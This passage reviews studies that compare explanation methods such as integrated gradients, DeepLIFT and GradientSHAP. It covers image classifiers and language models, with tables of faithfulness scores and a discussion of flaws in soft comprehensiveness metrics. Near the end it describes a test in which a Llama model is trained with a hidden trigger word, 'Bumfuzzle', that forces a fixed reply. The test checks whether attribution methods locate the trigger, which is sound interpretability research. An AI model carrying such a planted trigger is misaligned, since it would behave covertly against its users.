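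On larger photographs, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients did well on some metrics where KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM did badly, and badly on others where those two did well. The first three methods produce fine-grained maps, whereas Grad-CAM uses the last layers of an image network to mark broad regions, and KernelSHAP in this study scored whole segments of the picture. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this difference in granularity explains the results. If so, a comparison that uses only one metric could favour a whole group of methods because of the size of the patches that metric removes.

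In an image-by-image comparison, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on about 60% to 80% of the ImageNet images, depending on the metric, but had only a small advantage on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost all metrics. The two methods share the same backward pass, but DeepSHAP also averages over references, which isn't always worth the extra computation.

Gevaert and colleagues found that scores from different replacement values were usually closely related. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the mean colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those using blurring and 0.85 with those using random values. For insertion, the correlation between mean colour and random values was only 0.54 to 0.56. These correlations are across images for the same attribution method, so an image that scores high with one replacement tends to score high with another. The order of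 the methods can still change, as Picard and colleagues found.

The study also improves Sensitivity-n for large images. An ImageNet picture has about 50,000 pixels, so removing 100 random subsets of single pixels gives a noisy estimate. Gevaert and colleagues divided each picture into about 100 segments and removed random groups of segments. Across 100 repetitions on the same images, the segmented scores varied much less than the single-pixel scores. This makes differences between methods easier to detect, but the score no longer measures how well a method ranks pixels within a segment.

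In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues scored IG, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, but not DeepLIFT or GradientSHAP, using ResNet-50 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The first score below is comprehensiveness averaged over many cut-offs. The second is the first score minus the fall in the output from removing the least relevant pixels first.

| Attribution | Most relevant first | Difference between the two orders | Infidelity (lower is better) |
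|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |

Removing pixels in random order gives 0.599 on the first score, so most of the fall in output credited to IG would happen whichever pixels were removed first. The second score removes this shared effect, and Grad-CAM then ranks first because it is better at finding the parts of the picture that the network doesn't need. Removing the least relevant pixels first lowers the output by only 0.204 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.332 for IG (the first score minus the second).

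Li, Du and colleagues also trained a network on images with artificial patches that determined the correct label. All three methods scored at least 0.998 out of 1 at locating the patches, compared with 0.078 for random attributions, so this kind of test can identify useless methods but can't rank good ones.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with shapes and dinosaurs placed on textured backgrounds. When the background was unrelated to the class, the share of a convolutional network's attributions that fell inside the object was 94.9% for IG, 94.4% for DeepLIFT and 95.5% for gradient times input. These shares dropped to between 50% and 53% when the background helped predict the class. All three methods showed that the network had started to use the background, and IG's extra computation brought no visible benefit.

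On a vision transformer, DeepLIFT and gradient times input had identical averages and standard deviations on both sets of images. This would happen if Captum's DeepLIFT rules did not apply to any of the transformer's nonlinear parts, leaving only ordinary gradients. A result labelled "DeepLIFT" on a transformer may therefore be poor evidence about DeepLIFT, and comparing it with gradient times input is a quick way to check.

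### Where the results agree

The table brings together the results for the three methods and their close relatives.

| Question | Results | What the settings explain |
|---|---|---|
| Is IG or DeepLIFT more faithful? | Nearly tied for Lee and colleagues; IG ahead on comprehensiveness for Sithakoul and colleagues; DeepLIFT ahead for Fluri and Kalakoti and colleagues | Fluri compares attributions with the data instead of the network, and Captum may not apply DeepLIFT's rules inside the LSTM. The diamond result has no such explanation |
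| Does GradientSHAP differ from IG? | Practically equal for Fluri; expected gradients far ahead of IG with a black reference in *GANMEX* | The reference. On MNIST, the gap almost disappears when IG also uses an image from the second class |
| Which method has the best monotonicity? | DeepLIFT for the diamonds and the security alerts; expected gradients in *GANMEX*, with DeepLIFT behind IG | Three different formulas: neighbouring effects, apparently a pass rate, and a rank correlation |
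| Which method is most stable? | IG ahead of DeepLIFT, and GradientSHAP far behind, for Fluri; DeepLIFT far ahead of IG for Kalakoti and colleagues | Random sampling in GradientSHAP, and possibly very small DeepLIFT attributions on the LSTM |
| Do several references help DeepLIFT? | Yes on ImageNet, no on MNIST, for Gevaert and colleagues | The direction depends on the dataset, with the same metrics |
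| Is the extra work worth it compared with gradient times input? | Yes on most of the tabular tests with known answers, no for locating objects, for Lee and colleagues | Locating an object requires only a rough map, while the tabular tests check the amounts |

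## What comparisons on text and language models found

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up an embedding for each token. IG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP give an attribution to every number in every embedding, and researchers comparing the methods usually add up the attributions within each embedding to get one per token. If the original attributions satisfy completeness, so do the sums.

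### Tokens as features

Tokens don't always match the units that people read. In an example from *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), the tokeniser of the language model RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three pieces. The paper adds their attributions to get one number for the word. Meaning can also belong to a phrase. In a sentence containing "are not lazy", most of the attribution went to "not", so the paper groups words by grammar before displaying them.

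Text often contains redundant features because words repeat. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) shows a medical abstract in which the 20% of tokens that DeepLIFT ranks highest include several mentions of the same drug. Each mention is a separate feature, but removing one may barely change the model's output while the others remain, as with x1 and x2 in the example network.

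Another problem with IG on text is that it averages slopes at points that never occur as inputs in normal use. An embedding halfway between zero and "good" doesn't correspond to any word, whereas a pixel halfway between black and white is an ordinary grey. These points don't change the total attribution, but unusual slopes there can shift credit from one token to another.

### Two changes to IG's path

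In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized IG, which replaces IG's straight-line path with a bent one through points near the embeddings of real words. It still satisfies completeness, but searching for suitable words takes a lot of computation. According to the marker paper, Sanyal and Ren's own results showed no consistent improvement over IG on RoBERTa.

Enguehard's Sequential IG, from 2023, handles one token at a time. It keeps all the other tokens as they are and follows a straight line from the embedding of the mask token to that of the real token. Only one token changes along this line, so adding up its attributions gives

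ai = f(x) − f(x with token i masked)

Sequential IG scores each token by the effect of removing that token alone. With 0 as the mask, it gives (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1) for the example network. These scores leave out the joint effect of x1 and x2, so they violate completeness. Running the model one extra time per token would give the same scores without computing gradients.

### All three methods on one classifier

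The marker paper compared IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Sequential IG on BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores texts for agency, meaning a focus on setting and reaching goals. The texts were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from accounts of verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. Since agency can be positive or negative, the researchers ranked tokens by absolute attribution and measured the absolute change in the output.

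DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets, which the paper describes as consistent with Sanyal and Ren's findings. They were also much faster. The table gives average times for the very short tweets.

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| IG, 300 steps | 0.454 |
| Sequential IG, 300 steps | 4.655 |

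The researchers ran IG with 300 steps, and DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP with their standard implementations. The large number of steps explains little of IG's lead, because IG's comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves were almost identical at every setting from 50 steps up. Its tenfold running time was therefore probably unnecessary for its lead on these scores. If computing time is proportional to the number of steps, IG with 50 steps would take about 0.08 seconds, less than twice as long as DeepLIFT.

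GradientSHAP's low scores may come from using too few samples. The study used Captum, which defaults to five, and the short running time is consistent with a small number. More samples would probably close much of the gap with integrated gradients (IG) if both methods used the same reference.

DeepLIFT has no steps or samples to increase. It may have scored low because the researchers chose IG's reference using the same texts and scores as the comparison, but did not tune DeepLIFT. This probably gave IG only a small advantage, because three of the four references they tried for it gave almost the same scores. The fourth, the mask token, was consistently worse, although it had the smallest completeness error.

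The software is a more likely explanation, because Captum's DeepLIFT may have used ordinary gradients inside RoBERTa, as it may have in the vision transformer. Including gradient times input in the comparison would have helped to check this. The study is good evidence for choosing IG over Captum's DeepLIFT on a model like RoBERTa, but weak evidence about DeepLIFT's own rules.

Sequential IG improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. This is to be expected if Sequential IG measures the effect of removing a single word, since longer texts are more likely to contain several words with the same effect.

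Three psychologists also rated IG's highlights for 178 texts and found wrongly highlighted words in about 20% of them. These ratings measure plausibility, and they apply to attributions the program had already processed. It had grouped words, hidden values below the average and zeroed any attribution whose sign disagreed with the text's overall score.

### Choosing what to score when a model writes text

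A classifier gives one score per class, but a model that generates text produces a sequence of tokens. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers therefore have to define the output before they can compute an attribution or test it, and recent papers use several definitions.

The simplest option is to ask for a one-word answer. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) told models to classify film reviews with only the word "Positive" or "Negative", then applied the attribution methods to that word. For longer answers, they scored every fifth token and averaged the results.

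Their main scores compare all the next-token probabilities before and after a change to the input, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ · Σ (√p − √p′)²)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, where p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after words are removed. The distance doesn't distinguish between increases and decreases in the chosen token's probability. With only two possible tokens, raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.255, and so does lowering it to 0.25. A high score can therefore come from removing words that made the answer less likely.

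Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead keep the model's original response fixed and measure its log-probability after changing the prompt. This shows whether the change made that response more or less likely, but it may miss when the model would give the same answer in different words.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, remove the selected sentences from the prompt, have the model write a new response and check how much of a chosen sentence from the original response remains. One of their checks uses a second model to test whether the new response implies that sentence. They call the amount that remains generative comprehensiveness. Lower is better, the reverse of ordinary comprehensiveness, which measures what is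 lost. Generative sufficiency is also reversed, so higher is better.

A method can also get a better comprehensiveness score by removing more sentences, without ranking them any better. For GradientSHAP and the other token-based methods, Rezaee and colleagues add up the attributions in each sentence and select every sentence with a positive total, so a method that gives more sentences a positive total removes more of the prompt.

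Huang and Chan test two ways of handling a transformer's attention when tokens are removed. In the first, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, so other words can compensate for those removed. This tests what the model would do without the words. In the second, the model reuses its attention from the original text, so a change in the output mostly reflects the information that the removed tokens carried. This method stays closer to how the model computed the original output.

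### Soft comprehensiveness

Zhao and Aletras proposed a soft version of comprehensiveness, which removes part of every token instead of the whole of the top few. Attributions have to lie between 0 and 1, and for a token with attribution a, the program sets each number in its embedding to zero with probability a. A token with an attribution of 0.3 and an embedding of 768 numbers therefore loses about 230 of them. If p(x), p(x′) and p(0) are the predicted class's probabilities for the original text, the altered text and a text of all zeros,

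soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) / max(0, p(x) − p(0))

Soft sufficiency keeps each number in a token's embedding with probability a, the token's attribution score. Higher soft sufficiency is better. The metric is meant to account for the size of every attribution and to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that removing whole tokens creates, although partly erased embeddings aren't natural inputs either.

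Zhao and Aletras repeated Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity check, comparing real attributions with random ones. They used four text datasets, three transformer classifiers and five attribution methods. The hard scores in the table are averages over five cut-offs.

| Score | IG | DeepLIFT | Average of all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 42.8% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 51.6% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
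| Sufficiency | 36.8% | 29.4% | 34.9% |
| Soft sufficiency | 46.7% | 44.1% | 46.2% |

The soft scores did better than the hard ones, but 52.9% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The hard scores are also far below the 76.7% that Chan and colleagues measured for comprehensiveness with BERT. The max(0, ·) in the formula may be partly responsible, because it gives zero to every altered text that doesn't lower the probability, and a tie counts as a failure. The hard score also rated IG above random attributions more often than it did DeepLIFT, while the soft score did the opposite.

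### The flaw and its correction

In January 2026, Huang and Chan pointed out that soft scores depend on the average size of the attributions, because larger numbers change more of the input. On the example network, suppose a program sets feature i to 0 with probability pi, independently of the others. The expected fall is

0.4·p1·p2 + 0.3·p3 + 0.1·p4

Using IG's attributions as the probabilities gives an expected fall of 0.116. Multiplying every attribution by 3 raises the expected fall to 0.444, although the ranking and the proportions stay the same. A useless list that gives every feature 0.6 produces an expected fall of 0.384, more than three times that of IG's original attributions.

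Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama, Meta's open language model. Their version of the soft scores keeps or removes a token's whole embedding. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

| | IG | DeepLIFT | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of words kept or removed | 18 | 20 | 62 | 80 |
| Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
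| Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Random attributions did better than IG and DeepLIFT on soft sufficiency while keeping about four times as many words. On soft comprehensiveness, random attributions removed 80 words but scored no higher than IG, so the table doesn't show the same effect there. The argument still applies to both scores, as the example network shows.

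Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σi ai^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. All methods then keep or remove the same expected number of tokens. The program repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. On the example network with π = 0.6, IG's attributions become about (0.61, 0.61, 0.69, 0.49) and score 0.405, now higher than the useless list's 0.384.

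The correction doesn't remove every effect of scale. If a program first multiplies IG's attributions by 3, they average 0.6, so α is 1 and the score is 0.444 instead of 0.405. A comparison therefore also needs a fixed rule for scaling each method's attributions to the range from 0 to 1. Raising the attributions to a power also changes their proportions. x3's attribution falls from 3 times x4's to 1.4 times, so the corrected score tests the ranking of the attributions better than their sizes.

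### IG and DeepLIFT on larger models

Huang and Chan then compared nine attribution methods, including a random one, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They used three classification datasets and two in which the model writes longer text. They also tested eight of the nine methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison includes IG and DeepLIFT but not GradientSHAP. The deletion and insertion tests in the table measure how often the predicted class changes, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion, the reverse of the usual convention.

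| Test | IG | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Llama 8B (higher is better) | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| Deletion, Mistral 7B (higher is better) | 0.252 | 0.261 | 0.260 | 0.238 |
| Insertion, Llama 8B (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.213 |
| Insertion, Mistral 7B (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Corrected comprehensiveness, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.377 |
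| Corrected sufficiency, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.510 |

DeepLIFT scored slightly better than IG on deletion and insertion, the reverse of the result on BERTAgent. IG was run with only 16 steps to save memory, which is below the range where extra steps made no difference in the marker study, so too few steps could explain the small gap. Even with 16 steps, IG took 6.45 seconds per film review on Llama 8B, compared with 0.95 for DeepLIFT.

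DeepLIFT and gradient times input scored almost the same in every row, so the software may again have relied mostly on ordinary gradients. But on one of the smaller models, their corrected comprehensiveness scores for written biographies were 0.600 and 0.482.

Random attributions scored better than IG, DeepLIFT and gradient times input on corrected comprehensiveness for Llama 70B. They also tied with IG on one of the two smaller models, at 0.499. One possible reason is that the methods rank many words badly. Huang and Chan suggest another, that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all. If so, removing almost any large group of words changes the output, and a good ranking can score only slightly better than a bad one.

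Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected comprehensiveness on all three models, but two things weaken this result. First, the researchers tested a few settings for how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM used and kept the best one for each dataset. They did not tune the other methods this way. Second, on one of the smaller models, Grad-ELLM leads only because of the question-answering dataset BoolQ. Scores there reached 2.4 because removing some tokens changed the output more than setting every embedding to zero did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on that model, just behind DeepLIFT.

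### Comparisons that include GradientSHAP

Shilpika and colleagues included GradientSHAP, but not IG or DeepLIFT, in a comparison on six models with up to 1.7 billion weights. Their own method scores a token as

Ai = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown)]

A program computes the lower probability by trying every token in the vocabulary at position i and weighting each one by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This is conditional removal, so a token that is easy to guess from its neighbours gets a score near zero even if the model uses it.

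This method was reportedly better than the others, or close to them, in most cases on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related scores. The evidence is limited because it comes from only seven prompts and because the tests replace tokens, as the method does.

A token attribution can look odd and still be useful. In one example from Shilpika and colleagues, a small Llama model split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" got a negative score. Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the nonsense word "Passentence", but the model's answer became more coherent. The researchers suggest that prompts labelled "Passage" and "Question" were unusual in the training data.

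Rezaee and colleagues compared GradientSHAP with three other attribution methods on biographies that a model wrote from a list of facts. They checked whether the fact each method ranked highest was among those whose wording best matched the sentence being explained. It was in 99.6% of cases for a method based on attention, 34.6% for GradientSHAP, 15.9% for gradient times input and 12.8% for removing one fact at a time. This check measures plausibility, and removing facts scored lowest even though it directly tests how the model behaves without each one.

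### Texts with a known source

Some recent tests avoid removal scores by setting up cases where the source of the answer is known. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* gives models passages that contradict what they learned in training, such as one claiming that the Welsh football club Newport County is headquartered in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so an attribution should rank the passage's tokens higher than when the model answers from memory. When the model is given two conflicting passages, the attribution should point to the one that supplied the answer.

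Across five models and four datasets, IG and attention were of little use in most situations. The best method used the attention of the parts of the model most involved in reading the passage. All the methods were less accurate on longer passages. When there were two passages, IG and single-token removal tended to favour the one nearer the question. The researchers could detect this bias by swapping the passages.

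Under the framework, the answer word should also rank highest. This is more debatable, since the model has to connect "Ankara" with the club's name, and a faithful method could reasonably give the name a large share of the attribution. The position bias is stronger evidence against IG because it affects which passage IG selects, not just which word within it.

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with about a billion weights to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained a trigger, the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They also trained a more strongly optimised version, called the deterministic model, which solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the ordinary version. They scored attribution methods by the trigger word's share of the positive attribution, so a perfect score is 1. The score can fall below zero if the trigger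 gets a negative attribution.

| Method | Ordinary model | Deterministic model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that IG failed because its straight line passes through points between tokens. Another possible cause is that the output changes abruptly somewhere along the line, and a small number of steps could miss the change. A completeness check would help distinguish the two causes.

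The test suits single-token removal unusually well. The trigger alone determines the reply, so the output changes only when the trigger is removed, and there are no redundant words for the method to miss. Shapley value sampling also measures the effect of the other words when the trigger is absent, so its 0.669 isn't necessarily an error.

On the ordinary model, even removing the trigger directly produced only 8% of the positive attribution. Other words in the prompt must also have affected the reply's probability, so the expected answer, which attributes the reply entirely to the trigger, doesn't describe that model well. The deterministic model is the fairer test, and IG scored only 0.04 there, so it clearly failed to identify a word that the model was known to use.
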